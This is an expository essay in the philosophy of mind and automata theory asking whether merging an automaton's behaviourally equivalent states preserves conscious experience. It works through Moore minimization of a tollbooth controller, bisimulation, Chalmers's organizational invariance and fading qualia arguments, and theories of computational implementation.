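# Whether minimizing an automaton's redundant states preserves its conscious experience

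## The question and the ideas it depends on

An automaton has inputs, outputs, internal states, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and input. Minimization merges states that would produce the same outputs for any future sequence of inputs, giving a smaller automaton with exactly the same behaviour. Computer scientists do this routinely to save computing resources. Whether minimizing a conscious system would preserve its experience is a question in the philosophy of mind.

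The controller of an office elevator illustrates such a merger. Its inputs are button presses, sensor signals and timeouts, its outputs drive the motor and the doors, and its states are conditions such as "idle at floor 1 with doors closed" or "doors open at floor 3". *Canonical Functionalism*, by the consciousness researchers Kanai and Ma (2026), uses this example to introduce redundant states, which many automata have. Suppose the electronics can store "doors open at floor 3" in either of two memory registers. These are two physical states, but in both, the close-door button closes the doors, the alarm button starts the emergency mode, and the car goes next to floor 7 if someone is waiting there. An engineer could rebuild the controller with a single register without changing anything a passenger could notice.

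Nobody worries about what the elevator loses when its redundant states are merged. But suppose a conscious brain has pairs of states like these, which differ physically but never affect what the person does or says, and a surgeon rebuilds the brain so that each pair becomes one state. The patient walks, talks and describes her feelings just as before. The question is whether she still has the feelings she describes and, if so, whether they are the same ones. Her testimony doesn't help, because the surgery is designed to leave it unchanged.

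Treating a brain as an automaton with a finite list of states is an idealization, because neurons vary continuously. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012) defends this idealization in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993. He argues that biological noise would disrupt any process that relied on the tenth decimal place of a quantity. If he is right, a discrete description can capture everything in the brain that matters to the mind.

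### States, equivalence and the minimal machine

For Kanai and Ma, a state is a space of possible futures. Pick a state x of some machine and a finite sequence of inputs w, run the machine from x through w, and write down the output at the end. Call that output b(x, w). The complete table of these outputs, one for every possible sequence w, is the future behaviour of x. Two states x and y are behaviourally equivalent when their tables agree everywhere:

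b(x, w) = b(y, w) for every finite input sequence w, including the empty one.

Here, "every" includes input sequences that never occur in practice. If two states of the elevator would lead to different outputs only after somebody pressed the alarm three times in an overloaded car, they are not equivalent, even if nobody ever does this. Equivalent states need not lead to the same next state, however. The controller may keep using register A after starting in A, and register B after starting in B, as long as the successor states are also equivalent.

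Equivalent states of one machine are redundant. To get the minimal machine, we drop every state the machine can't reach from its starting state and merge all the equivalent ones. Redundancy and minimality are relative to an interface, meaning the set of inputs, outputs and interventions that count. A technician with a probe on register A could immediately distinguish the elevator's two states, so calling them redundant assumes that probes do not count.

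Merging states can simply tidy up a machine, as the elevator example suggests, but it can also remove much more. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) describes two machines that show this. One outputs zero whatever its input. The other takes a number and works exhaustively through the calculation that determines whether it is prime, but outputs zero at every step and at the end, whatever the result. Every state of this second machine has the same future behaviour, which is to output zeros forever, so its minimal machine has a single state and does none of the arithmetic. States that are redundant in this technical sense can include all of a system's inner workings, so merging them may not be harmless, even though the everyday meaning of "redundant" suggests that it is.

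### Experience and functionalism

"Experience" here means what it is like to be the system, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel put it, including how a headache feels or how red looks. Chalmers distinguishes these phenomenal properties from psychological ones, such as learning and perception, which he defines by their causal roles. A system that detects and avoids damage has something like pain in the psychological sense. Whether the damage hurts is a question about phenomenal properties, and so is whether merging redundant states preserves experience.

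Functionalism defines a mental state by its typical causes, its interactions with other inner states, and its effects. On this view, pain is whatever state follows injury, seizes attention, combines with beliefs to produce plans for relief, and leads to wincing and complaint. The material does not matter, so a silicon system with the right organization could be in pain too. Behaviourism, by contrast, identifies mental states with dispositions to behave. Functionalists also count the inner states and the relations between them, so they can allow, as Chalmers does, that two systems with the same behavioural dispositions differ mentally. Merging redundant states bears directly on this difference between the two views, because it changes an automaton's inner states but preserves its behaviour.

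Some writers reject functionalism about experience altogether. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that consciousness is a metabolic process by which a living thing produces and maintains itself, so two systems can share their entire causal organization and still differ physically in the way that matters for consciousness. If so, the experience of the surgeon's patient would depend on whether the rebuilt brain is still the right kind of living process, and counting states would not settle this because an automaton's state table contains no information about it.

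### The principle of organizational invariance

Chalmers (1995) gives the most influential statement of the view that ties experience to organization in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. His principle of organizational invariance is that if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical experiences. A functional organization consists of a number of components, a set of possible states for each component, and the rules by which each component's next state and the system's outputs depend on the components' earlier states and the inputs. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organization and are in corresponding states at the time. The second condition is needed because a sleeping twin may share one's organization but not one's experiences. Chalmers means the principle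 as a law of nature. He grants that one can coherently imagine an isomorph with no experience, but argues that none could exist in the actual world.

Chalmers has two arguments for this, both of which involve replacing neurons with silicon chips that do the same local job. In the first, if the all-silicon isomorph at the end of the process had no experience, then experience would either fade along the way or vanish abruptly when a single neuron was replaced, which would be a discontinuity unlike any in known physics. If it faded, there would be a halfway system, which Chalmers names Joe, who watches a basketball game and sincerely praises the bright red uniforms but sees only tepid pink. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that Joe, who is rational and attentive, could be wrong about nearly everything he experiences. In the second argument, a surgeon installs a silicon copy of one neural circuit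 as a backup, with a switch between the two. If the material affected how colours look, flipping the switch could change the person's experience from red to blue and back, but the person would notice nothing because their organization would not have changed.

Neither argument is a proof, as Chalmers acknowledges. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) offers a reply to the first. Suppose that an experience is a holistic pattern of brain activity, and that "brain" has no sharp boundary. Then, as chips replace neurons, it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but it remains determinate that he has no other. He never sees tepid pink, and his experience never switches off between one neuron and the next. This reply depends on the change of material, so it would give no reason to think that merging states entirely in living neurons would affect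 experience.

Even if the principle is true, it does not settle what happens to the surgeon's patient. The two-register controller has two states where the one-register controller has one, so their states cannot be matched one to one. The two machines behave identically, but they are not isomorphs at the level of detail that distinguishes those two states. The principle covers only isomorphs, so it does not imply that systems with different organizations have different experiences, or that they have the same ones.

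A defender of preservation could try to adapt the fading argument by merging a brain's redundant states one pair at a time and asking where the experience fades. The patient's words would stay the same throughout, as Joe's do. But Chalmers also relies on Joe's inner functioning matching the original's part for part, which he says leaves Joe no room for a new belief, such as the belief that he is going blind. Each merger changes the patient's inner functioning, so the defender would need another reason to think that her beliefs about her experience stay the same and stay accurate.

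The phrase "fine enough grain" also raises a difficulty. For Chalmers, the relevant level of organization is one fine enough to determine a system's behavioural dispositions. A description of the elevator that omits which register is in use meets that standard, and the two controllers match at that level. On this reading, the principle would favour preservation. But the same reading risks making the prime-testing machine equivalent to the machine that only outputs zero, since a one-state description determines the behaviour of both. Kanai and Ma in effect adopt the coarse description. They propose the minimal machine as the formal version of the organization Chalmers had in mind and call this view canonical functionalism, though Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, soon judged it incomplete because it leaves out internal mechanisms.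 Chalmers's own definition does not fully fit the coarse reading, because he defines organization over components and a list of states has none.

### Machines with parts

Chalmers introduced the combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA, to represent a system's components explicitly. The state of a CSA is a list of the states of its separate parts, and each part has its own update rule, which may depend on all the other parts or only on a few neighbours. When the elevator is described as a CSA, its two redundant states are lists instead of simple labels: (register A: floor 3; register B: blank; doors: open) and (register A: blank; register B: floor 3; doors: open).

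Finite CSAs can compute only what simpler automata can, because replacing each complete list of part-states with a single unstructured state produces an ordinary automaton with the same behaviour. But the two differ in what a physical system needs to implement them. A system implements an automaton when its causal transitions mirror the automaton's. To implement a CSA, it must also have a separate region for each part, and the transitions must hold reliably for every combination of part-states, including combinations that never occur. A CSA with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible states, has 10^1000 combinations, and Chalmers concludes that very few physical systems could satisfy the constraints.

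Minimization, as defined above, operates on whole states and does not specify how to divide the resulting states into parts. An engineer building the smaller elevator controller has to decide what its parts will be, and the surgeon has to make the same decision on a far larger scale. "Merge the brain's redundant states" therefore describes many different operations. Some would leave nearly all the neurons and their connections as they were. Others would replace them with something unrecognizable that has the same behaviour and the same minimal machine. Someone who thinks experience depends on the interaction of parts can consistently expect it to survive the first kind of operation but not the second.

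### What might change, and what "redundancy" means

Whether experience survives minimization can be divided into three questions. The first is whether the minimal machine is conscious at all. Some philosophers think a system could have the right organization and no experience. They call this absent qualia, where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience. Ned Block's example is the population of China, organized to carry out the functions of a brain. The second question is whether the experience has the same character. The traditional worry here is inverted qualia, where a system makes all the usual colour discriminations but experiences blue when it looks at red things.

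The remaining question is whether there is as much experience as before. Amount is different from vividness, since a fainter red is a change in the experience's character. "Amount" here has the sense in which two people with the same headache have more pain between them than one person has. Mogensen attributes to Nick Bostrom the suggestion that Joe's experience has the same quality as the original but is smaller in quantity in this sense. The suggestion is controversial, and Mogensen argues that it does not by itself answer Chalmers, because it leaves open what happens at the end of the series. But it is coherent enough to show that a principle about "qualitatively identical" experiences does not settle how much experience there is.

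"Redundancy" also has several meanings, which variations on the elevator example can distinguish. In the original case, the controller writes "doors open at floor 3" in one register or the other. The two resulting states are equivalent alternatives, so the machine is never in both at once. If the controller instead always writes the record in both registers, so that one can serve if the other fails, the machine has part redundancy, meaning that identical parts do the same job side by side. If a mechanical relay and a piece of software can each stop the doors from opening while the car is moving, the machine has different structures that can perform the same function, which biologists call degeneracy.

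Duplicate parts do not imply redundant states. If the controller's two registers always hold the same record, it can reach (3, 3) and (5, 5) but never (3, 5). It therefore has as many reachable states as a controller with one register, and there are no states for minimization to merge. The two controllers are isomorphic as simple automata, and only a description in terms of parts, such as a CSA, shows that one has a spare register. Redundant states do not imply duplicate parts either, since the prime-testing machine has many redundant states but need not contain two parts that do the same job.

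Chalmers's thought experiment with the switch also includes a spare part. He holds that installing the backup circuit leaves the person's experience of red unchanged, because a circuit with no effect on the rest of the brain is as irrelevant as something the person has eaten. That is plausible for the character of the experience. But in one version of the case, the backup receives all the same signals as the neural circuit and goes through the corresponding states in step with it, and only its outputs are disconnected. Chalmers's argument does not cover the separate question of whether a second circuit running in parallel adds to the amount of experience.

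## How an automaton is minimized and what the smaller machine leaves out

A coin-operated tollbooth is simple enough to minimize by hand. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, describe one that lifts its barrier after every eighth quarter. Its controller has eight states, 0 to 7. Each coin advances it one state, and from 7 it returns to 0. Suppose the operator halves the toll but keeps the controller, and wires the barrier to lift in state 4 as well as in state 0. The barrier now depends only on a count to four, although the controller still counts to eight.

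The controller is a Moore machine, a kind of automaton named after Edward Moore, who published a method for minimizing such machines in 1956. A Moore machine has four components:

- a set X of states, here the numbers 0 to 7;
- a start state x0, here 0;
- a transition function δ, which gives the next state δ(x, i) for any state x and input i. Here the only input is a coin, so δ(3, coin) = 4 and δ(7, coin) = 0;
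- an output function o, which gives the output o(x) in each state. Here o(0) and o(4) are "lift", and the other six states have the output "down".

The output depends only on the state, so the barrier is also up at the start, before anyone has paid. A real tollbooth would need a fix for this, but the flaw doesn't affect the minimization.

The transition function δ takes one input at a time, so applying it repeatedly gives δ*(x, w), the state reached from x after the input sequence w. If ε is the empty sequence and wi is the sequence w followed by the input i, then δ*(x, ε) = x and δ*(x, wi) = δ(δ*(x, w), i). The future behaviour b(x, w) is o(δ*(x, w)). As before, x and y are equivalent, written x ~ y, if their future behaviours agree for every w.

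In the tollbooth, an input sequence is a number of coins. From state 3, the outputs are down, lift, down, down, down, lift, and so on. State 7 gives the same outputs, so 3 ~ 7. States 2 and 3 both have the barrier down, but a single coin distinguishes them.

### Why merging works

If an engineer merges 3 and 7, the new state needs a single next state. But 3 leads to 4 and 7 leads to 0, so the merger only makes sense if 4 and 0 also become one state. They do, and Kanai and Ma give the short proof that this works for every Moore machine. Suppose x ~ y, and take any input i and any later sequence w. Starting from δ(x, i) and running through w is the same as starting from x and running through i and then w. Therefore

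b(δ(x, i), w) = b(x, iw) = b(y, iw) = b(δ(y, i), w).

The middle step holds because x and y agree on all sequences, including iw. Since w could be any sequence, δ(x, i) ~ δ(y, i), so equivalent states have equivalent successors. If [x] is the class of all states equivalent to x, the merged machine goes from [x] to [δ(x, i)] on input i and has output o(x) in [x]. Every member of the class gives the same next class and the same output.

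Cruder groupings lack this property. If the engineer merged all six states with the barrier down, a coin would have to move the machine from the merged state to both "lift" (because 3 leads to 4) and "down" (because 1 leads to 2).

### Finding the equivalent states

Moore's method avoids having to check infinitely many input sequences. It starts with large groups of states and splits them in rounds. Two states stay together after a round only if they were together before it and, for each input, both move to the same group. *Minimization of Automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) describes the method in detail.

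The tollbooth's states start in two groups based on output, {0, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7}. A coin takes 3 and 7 into {0, 4} but keeps the other four states with the barrier down in the larger group, so the first round splits off {3, 7}. In the second round, a coin takes 2 and 6 into {3, 7} but leaves 1 and 5 in {1, 2, 5, 6}, so {2, 6} separates from {1, 5}. The groups are now {0, 4}, {1, 5}, {2, 6} and {3, 7}. The third round splits nothing, because a coin takes both members of each group into the same group. Later rounds can't split anything either, since each round depends only on the grouping before it. The minimal machine therefore has four states, which it visits in a cycle.

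After h rounds, two states are in the same group if and only if they give the same outputs after every sequence of at most h inputs. For a machine with n states and two possible outputs, h never needs to exceed n − 2, according to *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009). So six coins are enough to distinguish any two non-equivalent states in an eight-state machine of this kind, and two are enough for the tollbooth.

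The bound is much less helpful for anything like a brain. Chalmers's automaton with 1,000 parts can have 10^1000 states, so in the worst case a tester would need sequences almost 10^1000 inputs long to distinguish two of them. Berstel and colleagues report that only a few automata need more than about log n rounds, which for 10^1000 states would mean sequences of a few thousand inputs. But there are far too many sequences of that length to try, so the surgeon who wants to merge a patient's redundant states could not find them by testing her responses and would have to know her brain's transition rule.

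### The missing bit

The states in each merged pair differ by four, so in binary they differ only in the top bit. For example, state 0 is 000 and state 4 is 100. If the controller stores its count in binary, merging removes the top bit and keeps the two lower ones.

The top bit flipped whenever a coin arrived while both lower bits were 1, so it depended on them. But neither of the lower bits depended on it, and neither did the barrier, which lifts when both lower bits are 0. In this respect, the top bit was like Chalmers's backup circuit with its outputs disconnected.

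The redundancy need not be in a separate part. Hanson and Walker build their tollbooth controller from three bits in two ways. One circuit uses ordinary binary, read from the lowest bit, so each bit depends only on itself and on lower bits. For the other, they assign the labels at random, so states 0 to 7 become 000, 110, 010, 101, 111, 011, 001 and 100. This circuit has feedback, because its bits depend on each other in both directions. Both circuits have the same state diagram, a single cycle of eight states.

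In their version only state 0 lifts the barrier, so no states are equivalent and none can be merged. With the halved toll, states 0 and 4 become equivalent in both circuits. In the randomly labelled circuit, these states are 000 and 111, which differ in every bit. No bit is superfluous in that circuit, because knowing any two of the three is not always enough to tell whether the barrier is up. An engineer can minimize the binary circuit by removing a component, but would have to redesign the randomly labelled one. Minimization treats both circuits alike because it uses only the state diagram.

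### Why there is only one minimal machine

The minimal machine depends only on the original machine's behaviour. If two machines give the same output after every input sequence, their minimal machines are isomorphic, meaning they differ at most in the names of their states. This is a version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If minimization always preserved experience, machines with the same behaviour would therefore have the same experience.

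In their proof, Kanai and Ma build a machine from behaviour alone. Let B(u) be the output after input sequence u from the start. For each u, the residual behaviour B_u is a table of what the machine will do after u, so B_u(v) = B(uv). These tables are the new machine's states. The start state is the whole behaviour B, an input i leads from B_u to B_ui, and the output in B_u is its first entry, B(u).

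In any machine with behaviour B, the state reached after a sequence u can be matched with the table B_u. Two sequences that lead to the same state have the same future, and so the same table, which makes the match consistent. The match also preserves outputs and transitions. Two reachable states have the same table exactly if they are equivalent, so merging equivalent states turns the machine into a copy of the one built from tables. That copy depends only on B, so every machine with behaviour B produces the same result, whatever its internal design.

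The tollbooth has infinitely many possible histories, one for each number of coins, but only four different tables. The barrier first lifts now or after one, two, or three more coins, depending on the table, and then lifts every four coins.

The method of minimization makes no difference to the result. Peyrière (2021), in *Moore machines duality*, minimizes a machine without grouping any states. He builds a second machine whose states are tests on the first. Each test is an input sequence together with the output it would produce from every state of the first machine, and tests with the same outputs count as one. Repeating this construction on the second machine gives the minimal machine. In his example, the original machine has three states, the second has four, and the minimal machine has two.

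### Bisimulation

Computer scientists also compare machines by matching their moves. Rutten (1998), in *Automata and Coinduction (an exercise in coalgebra)*, defines a bisimulation between two deterministic automata as a relation R between their states such that, whenever R pairs x with y,

1. x and y have the same output, and
2. for every input i, R also pairs the state that follows x with the state that follows y.

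Two machines are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs their start states. A bisimulation need not be one to one, so it can pair a state of one machine with several states of the other.

Every machine is bisimilar to the machine that results from merging its equivalent states. The relation that pairs each state x with its class [x] shows this. Paired states have equal outputs because the merged machine has output o(x) in [x]. Input i takes x to δ(x, i) and [x] to [δ(x, i)], so the next states are also paired. In the tollbooth, this relation pairs both 3 and 7 with {3, 7}. Bisimulation became prominent in the study of concurrent programs, but *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) traces its roots to automata theory, quoting the computer scientist Davide Sangiorgi, who includes the minimization algorithm of the 1950s in that history.

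For deterministic machines, two states are bisimilar exactly when they have the same input-output behaviour. States with the same behaviour need not be bisimilar in nondeterministic machines, where the same state and input can lead to different next states. *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (2023) illustrates the difference with Robin Milner's example of two vending machines. Both allow the sequences "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", but in one the customer can choose after paying, while in the other the coin leads unpredictably to a state with only tea or a state with only coffee.

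Brains are noisy, so it matters how minimization works on machines that aren't deterministic. According to Berstel and colleagues, a nondeterministic automaton can have several different smallest equivalents, so "the minimal machine" is not well defined if it means the smallest one that allows the same sequences. Merging bisimilar states avoids this problem. *Fast Coalgebraic Bisimilarity Minimization* (Jacobs and Wissmann, 2022) applies the same refinement procedure to machines with random transitions. In one of its examples, three states each have a probability of 1/2 of moving to a fourth state, but they differ in how the remaining probability is divided among the three. The procedure merges the three into one state, which has a probability of 1/2 of returning to itself.

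### Deleting states and merging them

Minimization also removes states that the machine cannot reach from its start state. Suppose the tollbooth controller has a ninth state, left over from an earlier design, in which a siren sounds, and no number of coins leads to it. Deleting this state doesn't change which states the controller goes through, whatever the drivers do. Merging 3 with 7, however, changes what happens inside the controller every time someone pays.

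A state is "unreachable" if no input sequence leads to it, which is a stronger condition than the machine never happening to visit it. Whether a state is unreachable depends on where the machine starts. Rutten leaves the start state out of his definition of an automaton and considers the part of the machine reachable from a given state. If the surgeon takes the patient's present state as the start, the states of her early childhood may all be unreachable. Preventing her brain from entering them would then change nothing that happens to her from that point on.

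Deletion therefore looks safer than merging, at least for anyone who thinks that experience depends on what actually happens in a system. But it can still matter by Chalmers's standard for implementing a combinatorial-state automaton, which also covers combinations of states that never occur. If an engineer made it physically impossible for the elevator controller with duplicate records to hold floor 3 in one register and floor 5 in the other, no event in the elevator's history would change, but the controller would no longer implement the same automaton.

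### What the minimal machine keeps and loses

For the tollbooth with a binary counter and the halved toll, minimization has these effects:

| | Original controller | Minimal machine |
|---|---|---|
| Output after n coins | Lift if n is a multiple of 4 | The same |
| Transitions between classes | {0, 4} → {1, 5} → {2, 6} → {3, 7} → {0, 4} | The same |
| Number of states | 8 | 4 |
| Coins until the internal state repeats | 8 | 4 |
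| Division into parts | Three bits | None specified |
| Internal changes with no outward effect | The top bit flips every four coins | None |

The minimal machine also stores less about the past. A technician who opens the original controller can tell whether three or seven coins have arrived since it was last in state 0, but the minimal machine has no record of this. The equivalent in a brain would be losing a trace of some past event, where the trace could never influence anything the person says or does. Kanai and Ma's later construction can retain some of these differences because it also accounts for internal interventions, such as perturbing a perceptual feedback loop.

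Minimization can change a machine more drastically than by shortening its cycle. Kanai and Ma describe a four-state machine that receives zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. States a and b output "even", and c and d output "odd". A one switches the machine between the even pair and the odd pair. A zero doesn't affect whether the number of ones is even or odd, but it still switches the machine between a and b, or between c and d. A machine in state a therefore alternates between a and b for as long as it receives only zeros.

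The minimal machine has two states, Even and Odd. A zero in Even leads back to Even, so it stays in one state where the original machine alternated endlessly. Any cycle whose states are all equivalent collapses into a single state in the same way. In the prime-testing machine that always outputs zero, the whole calculation collapses into one state.

This is a problem for the idea that experience changes because something in the brain is changing. *The Stream of Computation* argues that today's AI systems lack internal dynamics that persist in an unbroken stream, which it considers an ingredient of consciousness. Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan criticize a leading theory of consciousness for neglecting the continuity and flow of experience in *In search of lost time*. Neither work is about minimization. But suppose a cycle like the one between a and b produced a felt alternation in a conscious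 system. If felt change requires internal change, merging the two states would end that alternation.

A defender of preservation can reply that equivalence is a strict condition. A woman silently counting to ten behaves the same outwardly at three as at seven, but minimization would keep the two states separate, because one possible input is the question "What number have you got to?" and her answers would differ. It would also preserve differences in daydreams, moods and passing thoughts if some question or event could ever bring them out. Merging removes only internal changes that could never affect her behaviour. If such a change were felt, she could never mention it, and no memory of it could affect what she did.

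Another possible reply is that the minimal machine still takes a step each time a zero arrives, even though the step leads back to the same state. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that models of digital computation count steps and ignore how long they take. It quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who asks whether, if someone paused a computation in the middle of an experience for 1,000 years, the experience would stretch over that time or the subject would feel nothing. If felt change depended on the number of steps, merging would preserve it, because both machines take one step per input. But a machine with a single state also takes one step per input, and it is hard to see what could be changing for it.

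The reply about the silent counter is better, but it shows only that minimization preserves every change the woman could ever report. To conclude that it preserves every change she feels, the defender must also assume that she can't feel a change that could never show in her behaviour. Someone who ties felt change to internal change itself has no reason to accept this.

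## What a physical system with redundant states already computes

On an influential account of what it takes for a physical system to run an automaton, the patient's brain already runs the minimal machine before the surgeon operates. The operation only stops it from also running the larger one. Whether this affects her experience depends on which of the two machines her experience depended on.

### Implementation as a mapping

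In Chalmers's theory of implementation, a physical system P implements a simple automaton M if some mapping f from P's internal states, inputs and outputs to those of M meets the following condition for every transition of M. If M goes from state S to state S′ on input I and produces output O′, then whenever P is in a physical state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this must reliably cause P to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and produce an output that f maps to O′.

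The physical state s includes every physical detail of the system, so many physical states can map to one formal state. If the tollbooth controller has 011 in its three memory cells, it is in state 3 whether it is warm or cold. A one-to-one match between physical and formal states would be too demanding because, as Miłkowski (2011) points out in *Beyond Formal Structure*, it would leave no room for physical states that don't matter to the computation, such as a sticker peeling off a laptop. Chalmers's definition instead matches each of M's states to its own group of physical states.

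The word "reliably" is there because of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A rock never returns to exactly the same physical state, so we can divide the states it passes through between 12:00 and 12:07 into seven stages and call them A, B, A, B, A, B and A. The rock then seems to implement a machine that alternates between two states, and with similar groupings it would seem to implement any other automaton without inputs. Chalmers replies that the rock only happened to go from A to B, and might have done something else if its surroundings had been slightly different. In a real implementation, each state must lead to the right next state however the system got there, and this must hold for every transition in the table, including those that never occur.

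Sprevak (2012) emphasizes in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that the existence of such a mapping doesn't depend on anyone having found it or having a use for it. One object can therefore implement many automata at once. Everything implements the automaton with a single state, and Chalmers's desktop computer was running a text editor and a clock program while he wrote.

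### The asymmetry

Suppose that P implements M under the mapping f, and let q be the map that merges M's equivalent states, so that q(x) = [x]. Applying f and then q gives a mapping g from physical states to the states of the minimal machine M*:

g(s) = q(f(s)) = [f(s)].

The mapping g satisfies Chalmers's condition. If P is in a physical state s with f(s) = x and receives an input that f maps to i, it reliably enters a state s′ with f(s′) = δ(x, i), because P implements M. Therefore g(s′) = [δ(x, i)], which is the state M* enters from [x] on input i, since equivalent states have equivalent successors. The outputs also match, because merged states have the same output. If M has unreachable states, g can leave out the physical states that correspond to them, as Chalmers's definition allows. So P implements both M and M*.

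In the tollbooth with the halved toll, f maps a controller with 011 in its cells to state 3, and q maps state 3 to {3, 7}. The eight-state controller is already a four-state controller whose states can differ internally in ways that the four-state description omits.

A physical system that implements the four-state machine does not, in general, also implement the eight-state one. Suppose a four-state controller is built from two memory cells. To implement the eight-state machine, each of its four memory states would have to come in two physically different versions, and the controller would have to switch reliably between them every four coins. The controller's temperature varies, but not in step with the coins, and the controller need not have any other property that distinguishes the versions in the required way.

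The coins themselves could, however, if they fall into a box that nobody empties, because the box then keeps a complete record of the inputs. The controller and the box together have a different physical state for every number of coins, and one can map these states to 0 to 7 by counting in eights. All the transitions are reliable, so the tollbooth as a whole implements the eight-state machine even though its controller has only four states. Chalmers describes a general version of this. A machine that only outputs zero implements the prime-testing machine if someone adds a record of its inputs and a dial that stays wherever it is set. He finds this counterintuitive but accepts that it follows from the definition for simple automata. The asymmetry therefore holds only if the smaller system contains no suitable record of its past.

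With that qualification, if implementing M* is sufficient for some experience, the patient has that experience before the operation and keeps it afterwards, because both her original brain and the rebuilt one implement M*. But if the experience depends on implementing M, nothing follows from the asymmetry about whether a brain that implements only M* has it. A defender of preservation can therefore use this argument to show that an experience survives the operation only after showing that M* is sufficient for it.

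The word "sufficient" also rules out some theories, such as the view that only the most detailed machine a system implements gives rise to experience. On that view, implementing M* is not sufficient, because M* gives rise to no experience while the system also implements M. Removing M would make M* the most detailed machine, and the patient could wake up with an experience she had never had before.

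### When the machines have parts

The argument so far concerns automata with unstructured states, which Chalmers considers too simple to capture a mind. A physical system that implements a combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA, also needs a separate region for each part of the automaton, so the mapping must take the state of each region to the state of the corresponding part.

Chalmers shows why the regions have to be distinct. Without that requirement, one could take any system that implements the corresponding simple automaton and define "part 1 has value 0" as the set of whole-system states in which the list should begin with 0. The system would then count as having parts, however it worked inside.

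This requirement stops the coin box from standing in for a missing memory cell. In the original binary controller, the top cell flips only when both lower cells hold 1. Suppose the box holds three coins and a technician sets the lower cells to 00. The next coin would have to leave the top cell unchanged, but if the lower cells held 11, the same coin would have to flip it. The box goes from three coins to four in both cases, so it can't represent the top cell. Chalmers finds that a system could satisfy the CSA definition through record-keeping alone only if every part recorded the previous state of every other part. A system with three parts would triple in size at each step, making it about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps. Sprevak nevertheless argues that Chalmers's account fails to block arguments like Putnam's. If he is right, a brain rebuilt as M* might still implement M, and the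 asymmetry would be weaker than it looks.

The other half of the argument, that the redundant system already implements the smaller machine, may also fail for CSAs. The composed mapping q(f(s)) works on whole states, but for a CSA it must also work region by region. Whether it does depends on both the old design and the new one.

If the engineer simply removes the top cell of the binary controller, the two remaining cells correspond to the two lower cells of the original. The elevator controllers also correspond, because the original's two registers together form one region that matches the smaller controller's single register.

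It does not work for the randomly labelled tollbooth circuit, where merging treats the states 000 and 111 as one. Suppose this circuit implemented a two-cell counter, with each counter cell corresponding to its own region of the circuit. Since the circuit has only three cells, one region would have at most one. That cell holds 0 in one of the merged states and 1 in the other, but the counter cell it represents must have the same value in both. That counter cell could therefore never change, whereas both cells of a two-cell counter do. So the circuit implements the minimal machine as a simple automaton, but it does not implement any two-cell version of that machine as a system of parts.

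Even the binary controller does not implement every two-cell version. If the engineer's new controller went through the values 00, 01, 11 and 10 instead of 00, 01, 10 and 11, its first cell would correspond to the original's middle cell, and its second to whether the original's middle and bottom cells differ. The two new cells would then correspond to overlapping regions of the original.

The surgeon faces the same problem. If experience depends on a CSA, and she merges states in a way that changes what each part of the brain does, she may build an organization that the patient never had. In that case, the fact that the old brain implemented the minimal machine as a simple automaton would not ensure that the patient's experience is preserved.

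Chalmers concedes that his requirement of distinct regions may be too strict. In a computer with virtual memory, one component's value can be in different places at different times. He suggests that such a computer could implement a complicated CSA in the strict sense, and that a purely mathematical relation connects that CSA to the simpler one. If merging equivalent states were an acceptable relation, the randomly labelled circuit would count as a two-cell counter. But if any mathematical relation were acceptable, the division into parts would no longer constrain anything. Chalmers leaves open how far the conditions can be loosened, and how widely the asymmetry argument applies to systems with parts depends on the answer.

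### Implementation by bisimulation

The philosopher and computer scientist Matthias Scheutz proposed a definition of implementation that would remove the asymmetry. In *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?* (2001), he argued that implementation should be based on bisimulation instead of isomorphism, because a definition based on isomorphism lets in unwanted implementations and doesn't fit the intuitions behind computational practice. He had already argued, in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* (1999), that accounts based on matching states to states can't overcome Putnam's argument.

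The tollbooth illustrates the second reason. An engineer who asks for a controller that counts to four will not normally reject one because it has a spare bit. The eight-state controller is bisimilar to the four-state machine, so by Scheutz's standard it still implements that machine despite the spare bit.

But bisimulation is symmetric. If the eight-state controller implements the four-state machine because the two are bisimilar, the four-state controller should implement the eight-state machine for the same reason. Each controller then implements both machines. Scheutz concludes that, in general, implementation can no longer distinguish isomorphic systems from merely bisimilar ones.

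He takes this to separate causal complexity from computational complexity. The eight-state controller has more internal activity, since its top bit flips every four coins, but its computation is no more complex. Miłkowski develops the distinction with a machine that replaces "T" with "F" on a paper tape and vice versa. If its reading head is so worn that it tears the tape, no symbol appears. An abstract description of the computation contains no information about wear, so it can't be used to predict this failure. Similarly, the binary controller and the randomly labelled circuit perform the same computation when they work, but they can fail differently. A jammed top cell in the binary controller would not affect the barrier, while a jammed cell in the randomly labelled circuit could make the barrier operate at the wrong times.

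Scheutz thinks his result leaves computationalism unaffected but has unclear consequences for functionalism. This is probably because a computationalist can accept that mental processes are computations in Scheutz's sense. A functionalist identifies mental states with inner states that have certain causal roles, and so has to say whether two bisimilar systems have the same inner states. If they do, merging redundant states preserves everything mental. Otherwise, functional organization includes something that Scheutz's definition of implementation leaves out.

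His definition therefore can't settle what happens to the patient. It guarantees that the rebuilt brain implements whatever the old brain did, but only because it doesn't count the difference between them as computational. Someone who thinks the difference matters to experience can accept the definition and conclude that experience depends on causal complexity.

Chalmers did not adopt the proposal. In *The Varieties of Computation* (2012), he answered a later commentary by Scheutz by pointing out that a physical system has many causal structures, one for each way of grouping its states. The eight-state controller has an eight-state causal structure and also a four-state one, which results from grouping state 3 with state 7 and so on. The minimal machine is isomorphic to the four-state structure, so Chalmers can agree with the engineer about the spare bit without giving up isomorphism. The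 four-state controller has no grouping that gives eight states with the right transitions, unless it has something like the coin box. His version therefore keeps the asymmetry between the two controllers, which makes it more useful for asking what minimization removes.

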